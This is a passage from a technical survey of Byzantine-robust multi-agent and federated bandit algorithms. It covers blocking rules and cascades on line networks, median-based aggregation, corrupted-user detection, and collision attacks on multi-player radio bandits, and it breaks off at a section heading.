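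Blocking also assumes that the same arm is best for every honest agent. Chawla, Vial and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider people who recommend pizzerias to each other but like different styles of pizza. A fan of Detroit pizza honestly recommends a place that a fan of Neapolitan pizza finds disappointing. If people don't know each other's tastes and use the blocking rule, each treats everyone with a different taste as malicious.

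Suppose 100 people are choosing among 100 pizzerias and two tastes are equally common. For each person, 50 others look malicious and 50 people share the work of exploring, so the factor is about 50 + 100/50 = 52. With the constants above, the bound is no better than for working alone. Plain gossip without blocking, with a small change to how agents choose which arms to keep, has a factor of about 4. This is because honest people with the other taste all end up recommending the same pizzeria, which takes only one set of trials to reject, while a malicious agent can recommend a different bad one each time.

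Blocking agents for bad recommendations helps when they keep naming new bad arms, but it hurts when their disagreement is honest and stable.

### The cascade on a line

On a complete graph, a mistaken block between two honest agents does little harm because a recommendation of the best arm can still spread by many other routes. A line has only one route between any two agents. Vial and colleagues proved in 2022 that if agents on a line use the same blocking rule, honest agents can have nearly linear regret until a time that is doubly exponential in K and H.

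To follow the cascade, suppose the servers are connected in a line and only server 1 has product A. With $\eta=2$, a block that starts at round $t$ ends at about round $t^2$.

Around round 16, four servers, none of them malicious, still have little information about the products. Server 1 recommends the wrong product to server 2 because of a few unlucky sales, and server 2 blocks it until round 256. Server 2 recommends the best product it has to server 3, but server 3 already has a better one, so it blocks server 2 until round 256. Server 4 blocks server 3 for the same reason.

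The blocks end at round 256, so server 2 can query server 1 again, receive a recommendation for A and start testing it. But suppose server 3 queries server 2 just before server 2 begins to recommend A. Server 3 receives another inferior product and blocks server 2 until round 65,536. From then on server 2 always recommends A, the best product, but server 3 disregards its recommendations while the block lasts. Server 3's only other neighbour, server 4, has not received a recommendation for A either.

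At round 65,536, server 3 accepts the recommendation and learns about A. If server 4 has again requested a recommendation slightly too early, it blocks server 3 until round 4.3 billion. Each further link in the line squares the waiting time.

| Server | Round at which it first hears of A | Time at a million visitors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 22 seconds |
| 3 | 65,536 | 1.6 hours |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 12 years |
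| 5 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 50 billion years |

Until a server hears of A, it loses at least the gap between A and its own best product with every visitor.

A malicious server can make server 3 more likely to block server 2, which is honest, by recommending a fairly good product to server 3. Server 2's recommendation then looks poor by comparison, and server 3 blocks it. The blocking rule doesn't distinguish between a neighbour that is sending false recommendations and one that hasn't yet learned of a better product.

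The theorem is a weak prediction of what happens on a typical line, because the cascade needs one server after another to ask at the wrong moment. The explicit constant in the lower bound on expected regret is $9^{3-256}/15$, or about $10^{-243}$, so the bound guarantees an expected loss of one sale only after more than $10^{242}$ rounds. The theorem does establish that no proof can extend the complete-graph guarantee to all networks with a reasonable waiting time, because the doubly exponential term eventually outweighs any fixed constant as the line gets longer. Shorter cascades are much more likely, and the table suggests that three or four badly timed blocks are enough to ruin a server's results for years.

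### A rule that gives honest neighbours time to catch up

Vial and colleagues changed the conditions for blocking. Under the revised rule, an agent blocks a sender only if two things are true:

- The recommended arm did very badly, in the sense that the agent pulled it only a few times during the phase.
- The agent's own most-pulled arm has stayed the same for a long run of phases.

The old rule blocked a neighbour for recommending any arm that did not come first. Under the first condition, a neighbour is not blocked if the arm it recommended was a close second.

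The second condition stops the cascade. Suppose server 3 has favoured product B for a long time, and server 2 recommends something much worse. Links go both ways, so an honest server 2 would have asked server 3 for a recommendation during that time and tested B. By now it should be recommending B or something better, so it is probably malicious. But if server 3 switched to B only recently, server 2 may not have had the chance to learn of it, so server 3 does not treat it as malicious.

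This reasoning would fail if server 2 had been blocking server 3 and so could not have received information about B. To prevent this, the required run of phases is long enough for earlier blocks to expire. The reasoning would also fail on a network where advice travels only one way, since server 2 might then have no way to receive server 3's information.

Honest agents eventually stop blocking each other. Once phases are long, an agent rarely misjudges the arms it has, so it replaces its favourite only with a better one, which can happen at most K − 1 times. Between changes, its honest neighbours have time to hear about its current favourite, and after that they do not recommend anything much worse. The best arm can then spread from neighbour to neighbour much as it does in a group without malicious agents.

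With this rule, agent i's long-run regret on a connected network is of order

$$\Big(B_i+\frac KH\Big)\frac{\log T}{\Delta},$$

where $B_i$ is the number of malicious agents among its own neighbours. On a complete graph, $B_i$ equals B and the bound is the same as before. On a line, $B_i$ is at most 2, however many malicious agents there are elsewhere. An agent with no malicious neighbours has the same order of long-run regret, $(K/H)\log T/\Delta$, as if the whole group were honest.

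Having fewer links therefore reduces an agent's exposure. With 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 arms, the factor for each honest agent is 10 + 4 = 14 if everyone is linked. If each pair is linked with probability 1/4, an honest agent has 2.5 malicious neighbours on average and its factor is about 6.5. Its share of the exploration stays at 4, because the arms that other agents explore can still reach it indirectly.

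### Early losses are not local

The local bound covers the period after the best arm has reached everyone. A separate term, which does not grow with T, accounts for the wait before that, and distant malicious agents can affect it. A malicious agent next to server 2 can take up server 2's requests and delay its discovery of A. Server 3 and every server further along the line then receive A later, even if they have no malicious neighbours.

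These losses can be large compared with the long-run term. Suppose A's sales rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of the best product a server has. If the server waits 100,000 rounds to hear about A, it loses 10,000 sales. With $\gamma=4$, the long-run bound allows about 2,200 lost sales per inferior arm over a million rounds, so the wait loses as many sales as the bound allows for four or five extra inferior arms. A malicious neighbour adds about three inferior arms. So over a million rounds, an agent may do better with a few malicious neighbours and a short route to the best arm than with honest neighbours and a long route.

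The revised rule keeps the early term polynomial in K, $1/\Delta$ and the number of agents, whereas under the old rule it can become doubly exponential. This is the main improvement for an agent on a long line, even though the $\log T$ term is more prominent in the bound.

The local guarantee also requires that honest agents can reach each other through a path of honest agents. If a malicious server sits in the middle of a line, it can refuse to pass on A, and no blocking rule helps the servers beyond it unless one of them already has A. Those servers will settle on the best product available on their side, and their regret will keep growing linearly.

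### Simulations on complete and random graphs

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* tests the original blocking rule on complete graphs with 25 honest agents, 10 or 15 malicious ones, and 75 or 100 arms. The malicious agents either recommend arms uniformly at random or choose them with full knowledge of what the honest agents are doing. Some runs use synthetic rewards and others use film ratings from MovieLens, with films as the arms. Blocking generally left the honest agents with less regret than plain gossip did.

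These settings are demanding for the rule because up to 15 of 40 agents are malicious. If each agent has K/H permanent arms, the theorem's constants allow 41 inferior arms in the easiest case for blocking (100 arms and ten malicious agents), compared with 99 for an agent working alone. In the hardest case (75 arms and 15 malicious agents), they allow 55, compared with 74. The guaranteed long-run regret is therefore between about 40% and 75% of the bound for working alone, so even a modest improvement in the simulations would be consistent with the theory.

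In their 2022 experiments, Vial and colleagues also varied how densely the network was connected, linking each pair of agents with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. They compared naive, smart and mixed strategies for the malicious agents, again on synthetic data and MovieLens. The revised rule generally did better than the original one.

The experiments compare the two rules only on well-connected networks. With 25 honest and ten malicious agents and a link probability of 1/4, about 83% of honest pairs are either linked directly or share an honest neighbour. The best arm can usually reach an agent in one or two steps and by several routes, so a full cascade has little opportunity to form. For chains, rings and other sparse networks, where a single mistaken block can cut off many honest agents, only the proof supports the revised rule.

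## False reports sent to a central server

In a federated group, clients send a central server only summaries of their rewards, and they test only the arms that the server has kept. If false reports cause the server to drop the best arm, no client tries it again. In a gossip network, by contrast, each agent can test a recommendation before relying on it.

Demirel and colleagues give the example of a base station looking for the radio channel that works best across its coverage area. The station can measure the channels only at its own location, so it asks devices around the area to try them and report their average results. Honest devices in different places can get different results from the same channel, which makes false reports harder to recognise.

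### Averages, medians and medians of means

Suppose nine shops test product B and each sends the server its average revenue per visitor. The true figures are 26, 28, 29, 30, 30, 30, 31, 32 and 34 cents. Product A earns 40 cents. An attacker wants B to look better than A, so each malicious shop reports 1,000 cents for B. The table assumes that the malicious shops are those with the lowest true figures.

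| Malicious shops | Plain average for B | Median for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 138 | 30 |
| 4 | 462 | 34 |
| 5 | 570 | 1,000 |

One shop can move the plain average as far as it likes by reporting a more extreme number. The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted. If four of the nine shops are malicious, the median is still an honest figure and B still ranks below A, but if five are malicious, the median is a false report and the attacker controls the result.

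If the reports have a natural range, the server can reject values outside it, which limits how far each false report can shift the average. For example, a shop that reports a sale rate of 100% instead of 30% raises the average of nine reports by about 8 percentage points. Without such a limit, a tiny malicious minority can badly distort the average. Related learners are also vulnerable to small minorities. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra (2026) found that corrupting 0.1% of the agents made the estimates of federated Q-learning unusable with plain averaging, while a trimmed mean kept them stable.

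The median is robust to false reports, but it can be less accurate than the average when everyone is honest. For a large number of normally distributed reports, its variance is about 57% higher. If the honest reports are skewed, for example by a few very high figures, the median also converges to a different number from the average.

Median of means is a compromise between the mean and the median. The server splits the clients into random groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of those averages. A malicious client can spoil only its own group's average, so the result stays reasonable as long as more than half the groups contain no malicious clients. With nine shops in three groups of three, the method is guaranteed to withstand only one malicious shop, while the plain median withstands four. Larger groups average out more of the variation among honest reports,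 but they leave fewer groups, so fewer malicious clients are needed to spoil at least half of them.

### How Fed-MoM-UCB works

In 2022, Demirel and colleagues built median of means into a federated bandit algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB. It works in phases:

1. The server sends its clients a list of the remaining arms.
2. Each client pulls every remaining arm until it has s observations of it, and reports one average per arm.
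3. The server splits the clients into groups of q at random and computes the median of the group averages for each arm.
4. It drops every arm whose median is at least 2E below the highest one, where E is an allowance for error.
5. It increases s and starts the next phase.

The process stops when one arm is left or E has fallen to a preset level. The clients then divide their remaining rounds equally among the surviving arms. The allowance is

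$$E=\frac{c}{\sqrt q}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt s}+\sigma_{\text{client}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in a single reward, $\sigma_{\text{client}}$ measures how much honest clients' true averages differ, and $c$ depends on the malicious fraction α and the number of groups.

The server needs α, or an upper bound on it, and α must be below one half. It must form more than $2\alpha M$ groups, so that most groups are clean even if every malicious client is in a different group. Each group must therefore have fewer than $1/(2\alpha)$ clients, which means at most two if 20% of the clients are malicious.

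Demirel and colleagues proved that the team's regret is of order $\log T$ with high probability, if arms within a certain margin of the best one count as good enough. The logarithm comes from the number of clients, because the server needs on the order of $\log(KT)$ of them to make the medians reliable enough, while the number of times each client tests an inferior arm does not depend on $T$. In one simulation, this meant 89 clients for 50,000 rounds.

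### An error that more data cannot remove

As the clients collect more data, $\sigma/\sqrt s$ shrinks to zero but $\sigma_{\text{client}}$ does not. The server can guarantee to drop an arm only if its gap exceeds

$$\omega=\frac{4c\,\sigma_{\text{client}}}{\sqrt q},$$

which Demirel and colleagues call the unavoidable error margin.

This error arises because honest clients' reports differ. In the simulations, single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and honest clients' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose 20% of the clients are malicious and all of them report a high value for the same arm. Then 62.5% of the honest reports fall below the median of all reports. If the honest reports are normally distributed, this median is about 0.32 standard deviations above their average. The difference is about 0.05 after 10 observations per client and 0.0036 after 10,000. It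 never falls below 0.0032, because honest clients' true averages differ.

No method of combining the reports can remove this error entirely, since a malicious client can pose as an honest one with unusual customers. But the margin in the theorem is far larger than the effect just described. In this simulation $\omega$ is 0.139, while malicious clients in a very large group could hide a gap of only about 0.006 by raising the median of one arm and lowering that of another. The difference comes mostly from the general inequality behind the proof, which covers many kinds of distribution. Demirel and colleagues also conclude that recruiting more clients does not reduce the margin. However, if the differences among honest clients are normally distributed, extra clients make a plain median more accurate, until only the shift caused by malicious clients remains.

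The margin also affects what "regret of order $\log T$" means. The ten simulated arms have average rewards from 0.4 to 0.95, and the three best have 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95. With a margin of 0.189, all three count as good enough. If all three survived to the end and each client split its pulls equally among them, it would lose an average of 0.083 per round compared with always pulling the best arm, or about 4,200 over 50,000 rounds. The theorem's regret would exclude this loss, even though the loss grows linearly with $T$.

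### Fed-MoM-UCB under attack

Demirel and colleagues compared their algorithm with Fed2-UCB, a federated algorithm from 2021 that averages all reports and recruits new clients in every phase. They ran each setting 100 times.

In the harsher attack, 20% of the clients reported values between 0 and 0.1 for the three best arms and between 0.9 and 1 for the other seven. This lowered the average report for the best arm from 0.95 to 0.77 and raised that of the fourth-best arm from 0.75 to 0.79. Fed2-UCB settled on an inferior arm and had linear regret. Recruiting more clients didn't help, because the same share of the new ones was malicious. Fed2-UCB recruited about 1,240 clients on one schedule and 16,700 on another, while Fed-MoM-UCB eliminated all seven inferior arms with 89 clients.

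In the milder attack, the malicious clients again gave low values for the three best arms but reported honestly on the rest. With 20% malicious clients, Fed2-UCB had lower regret than Fed-MoM-UCB. With 25%, Fed2-UCB failed and Fed-MoM-UCB still worked. This is because the average report for the best arm fell from 0.77 to 0.725, below the fourth-best arm's honest 0.75. The two arms look equal when about 22% of the clients are malicious. A plain average can therefore work well under attack until a small increase in the share of malicious clients makes it fail completely.

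The groups in these two experiments had one client each, so the experiments tested a plain median. A third experiment, with 10% malicious clients, tried larger groups. For almost the same error margin, groups of four needed 362 clients, while groups of two needed as few as 123. Regret was lowest with 123 clients. Larger groups brought no clear benefit at these settings.

Clients can send far fewer reports if the server drops inferior arms a little later. In the first experiment, the upper bound is 1,923 reports per client when each client adds 10 observations per arm in every phase, and 15 when the number of observations doubles in each phase.

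In the simulations, the server is given the true fraction of malicious clients, which would rarely be known in practice. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that existing robust federated learning methods typically need an estimate of the number of malicious clients. An overestimate makes Fed-MoM-UCB more cautious and widens its error margin, while an underestimate can leave it with too few clean groups.

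### When each report is a vector

In a linear bandit, an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its d known features, with the same weights for every arm. The clients now report vectors of estimated weights.

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) presents RCLB, an algorithm for this problem. In each phase, the server chooses a small set of arms whose rewards are enough to predict the rewards of all the remaining arms, and tells each client how often to pull each arm in the set. Each client fits the weights to its own rewards and sends the fitted weights to the server.

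RCLB uses each client's weights to predict the reward of every remaining arm, then takes the median prediction for each arm. It drops arms whose median is too far below the highest median. The permitted distance is proportional to $(1+\alpha\sqrt M)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ halves in every phase and the term with $\alpha$ allows for false reports. The server could instead combine the clients' weight vectors into one robust estimate and use it to predict every arm's reward, but this can add a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret.

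With high probability, each honest client's regret is at most of order

$$\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\Big)\sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithms, for any α below one half. A client working alone has regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, so the factor in brackets measures the benefit of cooperation. For 100 honest clients it is 0.1. If ten of the 100 are malicious it is 0.2, and if 25 are malicious it is 0.35. A larger group helps only up to a point. With 10% malicious clients, the factor is 0.11 for a group of 10,000 and never falls below 0.1.

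Averaging M honest reports reduces their random error by a factor of $\sqrt M$ because the errors partly cancel. Malicious clients can all push in the same direction, so if they make up a fraction α of the clients, they shift the median by about α times the random error of a single report, however many reports there are. This shift equals the random error left after averaging when $\sqrt M$ clients are malicious.

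### Why the malicious fraction costs at least $\alpha\sqrt T$

Mitra and colleagues also proved that the term with α is unavoidable. They considered two versions of a two-armed bandit, with a different arm best in each and gaps of order $\alpha/\sqrt T$. Even T observations of an arm determine its average only to within about $1/\sqrt T$, so an honest client's record has almost the same distribution in both versions. The malicious clients can make the distributions identical by replacing only a fraction of order α of the records. The server then cannot tell the versions apart, so in at least one of them it keeps choosing the wrong arm. It loses order $\alpha/\sqrt T$ per round, which adds up to order $\alpha\sqrt T$ over T rounds, regardless of the number of clients.

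The proof applies to servers that assign the same arm to every client in each round, where each client is malicious independently with probability α. It does not establish whether the extra regret must also grow with the number of features, as the $\alpha\sqrt{dT}$ term in the upper bound does.

The example is also a worst case, because the gap between the arms gets smaller as T grows. For a fixed gap Δ, the steps of the upper-bound proof give a regret of order

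$$\Big(\alpha+\frac1{\sqrt M}\Big)^2\frac{d\log T}{\Delta}$$

for each honest client. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the first factor is 0.04. Cooperation then reduces the leading term to about a twenty-fifth of what it would be for a client alone, compared with a fifth in the worst case. How much damage malicious clients must be able to do when the gap is fixed is one of the questions that Mitra and colleagues leave open.

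The simulations of RCLB had 50 arms with five features each. In one attack, malicious clients subtracted 5 from high rewards and added 5 to low ones before fitting their weights. When 10% of clients were malicious, a version that used plain averages had linear regret, while RCLB's regret stayed sublinear and well below that of clients working alone. In a second attack, the malicious clients used the honest reports and the true weights to choose their own reports, so that the average of all reports equaled the true weights with their signs reversed. A server that relied on this average would rank the worst arm highest. The averaging version failed under this attack too, while RCLB's regret remained sublinear.

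### The geometric median

RCLB takes medians over a fixed list of arms. In a recommender system, the available options may change with every visitor and differ between clients. Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues studied this case in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022). They combined the reports with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors.

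The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. For vectors, it can differ from the median of each entry taken separately. Suppose three clients report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The separate medians give (0, 0, 0), although the entries of every report add up to 1. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which keeps that sum. One false report can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far, because making a distant report more extreme barely changes which point has the smallest total distance.

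In the Byzantine-UCB algorithm, each client runs a linear version of UCB with weights and confidence margins that it receives from the server. At fixed intervals, the client sends back a matrix that records which features it has tested and a vector that records the resulting rewards. The server computes the geometric median of the clients' matrices and that of their vectors, then derives new weights from the two medians.

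Part of the defence is to fix in advance when clients communicate. Some federated algorithms that assume no malicious clients let each client decide when it has enough new data to send a message, which keeps communication down to a logarithmic number of rounds. A malicious client could abuse this by requesting an update every round.

Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that Byzantine-UCB has an average regret of order $dT^{3/4}$ per client, up to logarithmic factors, with about $\sqrt T$ rounds of communication. The algorithm does not require α as an input, but its rate does not improve when α is low, and remains $T^{3/4}$ even when every client is honest.

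The rate is worse than RCLB's because honest clients see different options, so their summaries differ by order $\sqrt T$, and malicious clients can shift the geometric median by a similar amount. The confidence margins must therefore be wider by a factor of order $T^{1/4}$, which turns the usual $\sqrt T$ rate into $T^{3/4}$.

A second version uses a geometric median of means. It requires α to be known and at most one quarter. It splits the clients into three times as many groups as there are malicious clients, so at least two thirds of the groups contain no malicious clients. It also adds noise to protect clients' privacy, which raises the dependence on d.

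| Algorithm | What honest clients have in common | Needs to know α | Average regret of an honest client | Rounds of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-MoM-UCB | similar average rewards | yes | independent of T, above the error margin | adjustable, at least 1 |
| RCLB | the same arms and weights | yes | $(\alpha+1/\sqrt M)\sqrt{dT}$ | $\log(MT)$ |
| Byzantine-UCB | the same weights, options from one distribution | no | $dT^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
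| Geometric median of means | as for Byzantine-UCB | yes | $d^{3/2}(\alpha^{1/4}T^{3/4}+\sqrt T)$ | about $\sqrt{T/\alpha}$, at most T |

The last version improves slowly as α falls. Over a million rounds, the expression in brackets is about 11,000 with 1% malicious clients and 1,000 with none. For comparison, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000.

### When a client does better alone

A linear bandit learner working alone has regret of order $d\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is about a thirtieth of the bound for Byzantine-UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms. Judging by these bounds, a client that can trust its own rewards has no reason to join the group.

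Byzantine-UCB helps clients that may never learn the right weights from their own partly corrupted records. Jadbabaie and colleagues let the adversary corrupt a client in some rounds and leave it alone in others, and they count the client's regret in every round when it is not under attack. They show that if the clients don't communicate, the total regret can be of order $\alpha MT$. With Byzantine-UCB, a partly corrupted client uses weights that come mostly from reliable clients, so its regret in the clean rounds stays sublinear on average.

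Mitra and colleagues show that regret need not grow like $T^{3/4}$ when the options change. Their algorithm for this case has the same regret as RCLB, but all clients must see the same options at the same time and send the server every reward. This takes $T$ rounds of communication, whereas RCLB takes about ten with 100 clients, five features and a million rounds. It is unknown whether $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible rate when the options differ between clients. The only lower bound Jadbabaie and colleagues give grows like $\sqrt T$.

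All these guarantees hold whatever malicious clients send, so they also cover an adversary who alters a minority of clients' messages in transit. They depend on an honest server. For settings without one, Hu and colleagues have each agent trim its neighbours' reports.

### False reports that look ordinary

No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to be designed specifically for federated bandits. Recent attacks target federated model training, where clients send updates to a shared model. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), a coordinator jointly adjusts the updates of a group of malicious clients, and none of the tested state-of-the-art defences detected the attack reliably.

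Federated online learning to rank, where devices jointly learn how to order search results, may be the closest setting to federated bandits with a detailed published attack. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes an attack called Little Is Enough. The malicious clients compute honest updates from their own data and use them to estimate the average and standard deviation of everyone's updates. They then all report the estimated average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. These reports are close enough to the honest updates to escape notice, but they all pull the model in the same direction.

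The same idea would work on a server that uses a median, because a median depends on the order of the reports and not on how extreme they are. If 20% of clients are malicious, they can shift the median by at most 0.32 standard deviations. They can reach that maximum by reporting values only slightly more than 0.32 standard deviations below the honest average, which does as much harm as reporting minus one million. More than a third of honest reports are even lower, so a filter for extreme values would miss this attack, though it would catch the ones in the Fed-MoM-UCB simulations.

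The theorems already allow for such reports, so the guarantees still hold. However, these reports prevent a server from reliably identifying malicious clients from a single round.

### Identifying the culprits over time

In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) look for malicious users by comparing each user's behaviour over many rounds with that of similar users. One central learner sees each user's individual rewards, so the setting is not strictly federated. The learner recommends items to users who fall into an unknown number of clusters, and users in the same cluster share the same tastes. Some users occasionally give false feedback, with a total corruption of at most C.

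The learner starts by treating all users as one cluster and separates two users when their estimated tastes differ by more than noise and corruption could explain. It estimates tastes with a regression that gives less weight to feedback about items where it is still uncertain about the user, since corruption can do the most damage there. It also keeps an unweighted estimate for each user. The detection rule, OCCUD, flags a user if this unweighted estimate is too far from the weighted estimate for the user's whole cluster, since false feedback distorts the user's own estimate more than the cluster's.

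Wang and colleagues tested OCCUD over a million rounds on synthetic users and three sets of real ratings. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted user is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Data | Users | Corrupted users | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 |
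| MovieLens (films) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Amazon (products) | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.84 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 |

A simpler rule that compared two weighted estimates ended between 0.49 and 0.52 on all four, even though it was given the share of corrupted users. Detection therefore depends on keeping an estimate that corruption can distort.

OCCUD's results as a defence are less impressive. The corrupted users reversed their feedback only in the first 20,000 rounds, so even 180,000 rounds after the attack ended, OCCUD was still close to random guessing. The Amazon and Yelp data label suspicious users, but the experiments used these labels only to decide whose simulated feedback to reverse, so they do not show how well OCCUD would detect fake reviewers from their real behaviour.

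Excluding suspected users would be risky even with an AUC of 0.84. In the Amazon data, about 49 of 1,400 users are corrupted. If suspicion scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold low enough to catch half of the corrupted users would also exclude about 110 normal ones.

Wang and colleagues proved that after a long enough starting period, every user OCCUD flags is corrupted with high probability, but they do not guarantee that it flags all corrupted users. The synthetic experiment had 1,000 users, 50 features and one million rounds. For those numbers of users and features, the formula gives a starting period of more than two billion rounds, so the theorem does not apply to any part of the experiment.

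Detection also depends on having honest users for comparison. If a corrupted user is alone in a cluster, both estimates that OCCUD compares come from the same false feedback. If most of a cluster gives the same false feedback, its honest members may appear to be the corrupted ones.

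## Altered messages and deliberate collisions

When an adversary alters messages in transit, how well honest agents cope depends on whether it changes a few messages a lot or many messages a little. Radios that share a set of frequencies have a harder problem because they can signal to each other only by interfering with each other's transmissions, which any outsider with a transmitter can also do.

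### A few messages altered a lot

In *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, Dubey and Pentland (2020) assume that each reward report is false with probability p. A false report is a random draw from a fixed distribution that the receivers don't know, so it can be far from the true reward. In their main model the sender falsifies the report, but the result extends to tampering in transit. If each agent that relays a message falsifies it with probability p, and messages travel at most γ links, a report arrives false with probability at most γp.

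To estimate an arm's average, an agent splits its reports into two halves. It finds the shortest interval that contains most of one half, then averages the reports in the other half that fall inside that interval. This trimmed mean removes extreme values but not false reports that look ordinary, so the agent also widens its UCB margin by $\sigma\sqrt p$, where σ is the standard deviation of genuine rewards. The part of the team's regret that grows with T is then at most

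$$\bar\chi_\gamma\sum_{k}\frac{4\sigma^2\ln T}{(\Delta_k-2\sigma\sqrt p)^2},$$

where $\bar\chi_\gamma$ is the smallest number of clusters that cover the network when any two agents in a cluster must be at most γ links apart.

Dubey and Pentland state the theorem for $p<\Delta_{\min}/2\sigma$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, but the denominator requires $p<(\Delta_{\min}/2\sigma)^2$. With σ = 0.5 and a smallest gap of 0.1, the limit is 1% false reports, not 10%. One false report in a thousand doubles the bound for an arm with that gap.

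Forwarding messages over more links helps less if relays can tamper with them. On a line of 20 agents, forwarding over four links instead of one reduces the number of clusters from 10 to 4, but it can also quadruple the share of false reports, which doubles the smallest gap the agents can resolve.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and receivers reject values outside that range, a plain average has a better guarantee than the trimmed mean, because false reports can shift it by at most about p. At p = 0.001, the plain average shifts by at most about 0.001, while the trimmed mean's margin allows for a shift of 0.016.

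The experiment used rewards of this kind, with 200 agents on random networks, five arms that returned 0 or 1, and p = 0.001. The group had much lower regret than agents working alone. But Dubey and Pentland did not test a group that took plain averages of the same reports, so the experiment shows that cooperation still helps under light tampering but provides little evidence about the effect of trimming.

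### Many messages altered a little

In *One More Step Towards Reality*, the adversary can alter every message and choose each change based on what the agents have done so far. It can shift a reward by at most ε, a bound the agents don't know. The defence is a leader-follower scheme, with leaders placed so that every follower is within γ links of a leader.

Each leader works in epochs and estimates every arm's gap from the reports of the latest epoch, a method that Gupta, Koren and Talwar proposed for single learners in 2019. In the next epoch, it picks each arm with a frequency inversely proportional to the square of that arm's estimated gap. The leader rarely picks bad arms, but false reports never make it drop an arm permanently. Between epochs, it runs UCB on its own rewards for 2γ rounds while late messages arrive.

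Up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term of order $MK\log\log T$, the team's regret is at most of order

$$KMT\gamma\epsilon+\psi\sum_k\frac{\log T}{\Delta_k},$$

where ψ is the number of leaders. This can be far smaller than the number of clusters. In a star network with one hub and 49 other agents, a single leader at the hub is enough, but the network has 49 clusters when γ = 1.

The first term grows linearly with T for any fixed ε. Some linear term is unavoidable, as it is when an adversary alters rewards by a constant amount per pull, but the factor K looks avoidable. Alterations of at most ε shift a plain average by at most ε, so an ordinary UCB group eventually stops picking arms that are more than about 2ε worse than the best one. Its long-run loss from tampering is therefore of order $MT\epsilon$, or $MT\gamma\epsilon$ if every relay can add its own alteration. The agents don't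 need to know ε for this either.

The simulation had 50 agents, ten arms and 500 rounds. The best arm had a mean reward of 1 and the others 0.5, with a noise level of 1. The leader-based method had lower regret than plain sharing or working alone, and the regret of those two reportedly rose linearly as ε went from 0.001 to 0.01. It is hard to see how the tampering could have caused that rise, because the alterations were random amounts between 0 and ε, which raised every arm's reported average by about the same tiny amount, and agents working alone don't use messages. With the constants in the published algorithm, the first epoch would last about 90,000 rounds, so the 500-round simulation presumably used much smaller constants.

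### Radios that signal by colliding

In the standard model of radios searching for good frequencies, the arms are channels, and radios that choose the same channel in the same round all receive no reward. A team of M radios does best by spreading out over the M best channels, and its regret is the difference between the total reward from doing so and the total it receives. The radios have no separate link for messages, but each one detects when it has collided.

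Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, turned these collisions into a messaging system:

1. Each radio tries random channels until it finds one without a collision, and stays there. The radios then hop through the channels in a fixed pattern in which any two of them collide once. By counting collisions, each radio learns how many others there are and gets a rank.
2. All radios test the channels in turn, staggered so that they never collide. Each testing phase has twice as many trials per channel as the one before.
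3. They exchange their results in binary. To send a 1, a radio moves to the receiver's channel and causes a collision. To send a 0, it stays on its own channel.
4. They drop the channels that are clearly bad, assign the clearly good ones, and return to step 2 with the rest.

A radio that succeeded five times in seven trials sends five in binary, 101, by colliding, staying away and colliding again. A report needs only one more bit each time the number of trials doubles, so the regret from messaging grows more slowly than log T. This regret also grows like $KM^3$, so it can dominate in a large group.

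The regret from exploration is of order $\sum_{k>M}\log T/(\mu_{(M)}-\mu_{(k)})$, where $\mu_{(k)}$ is the average reward of the k-th best channel. A central controller that directs every radio has regret of the same order. Two published lower bounds implied that this was impossible, but their proofs did not account for the information that collisions can carry.

### How an outsider's collision becomes a false bit

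A hostile collision destroys one reward during testing, but during the exchange of results it can also turn a 0 into a 1, so that 101 becomes 111 and five successes become seven. Later reports are longer, and a false bit in them can do more harm. In a ten-bit report, a false leading bit adds 512 to a count that cannot exceed 1,023. In a group of five radios, this raises the receiver's pooled average for that channel by 10 percentage points. The other receivers get the correct count, so the radios may drop different channels and lose synchronization.

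Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Multi-Player Bandits and How to Robustify Them*, proved that a single attacker can force linear regret on SIC-MMAB with on the order of $K^2\log T$ collisions. Their 2022 preprint, *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, describes the attack. The attacker joins the group as an ordinary radio and picks a channel at random. It collides with one victim throughout the testing phases, so the victim records only zeros. It also fills the messages between the other radios and the victim with 1s, so every channel looks equally good in them. The attacker's own reports then make the channel it picked look best. The victim settles on that channel permanently, and the attacker stops transmitting.

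Attacking the counting in step 1 takes even less effort. An attacker can follow one radio through the hopping pattern and make it count more radios than there are channels, which takes at most 2K collisions, or 20 with ten channels. The radio then tries to use a channel that doesn't exist. It could easily reject an impossible count, but an attacker that stopped a little earlier would leave it with a plausible but wrong one.

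### RESYNC

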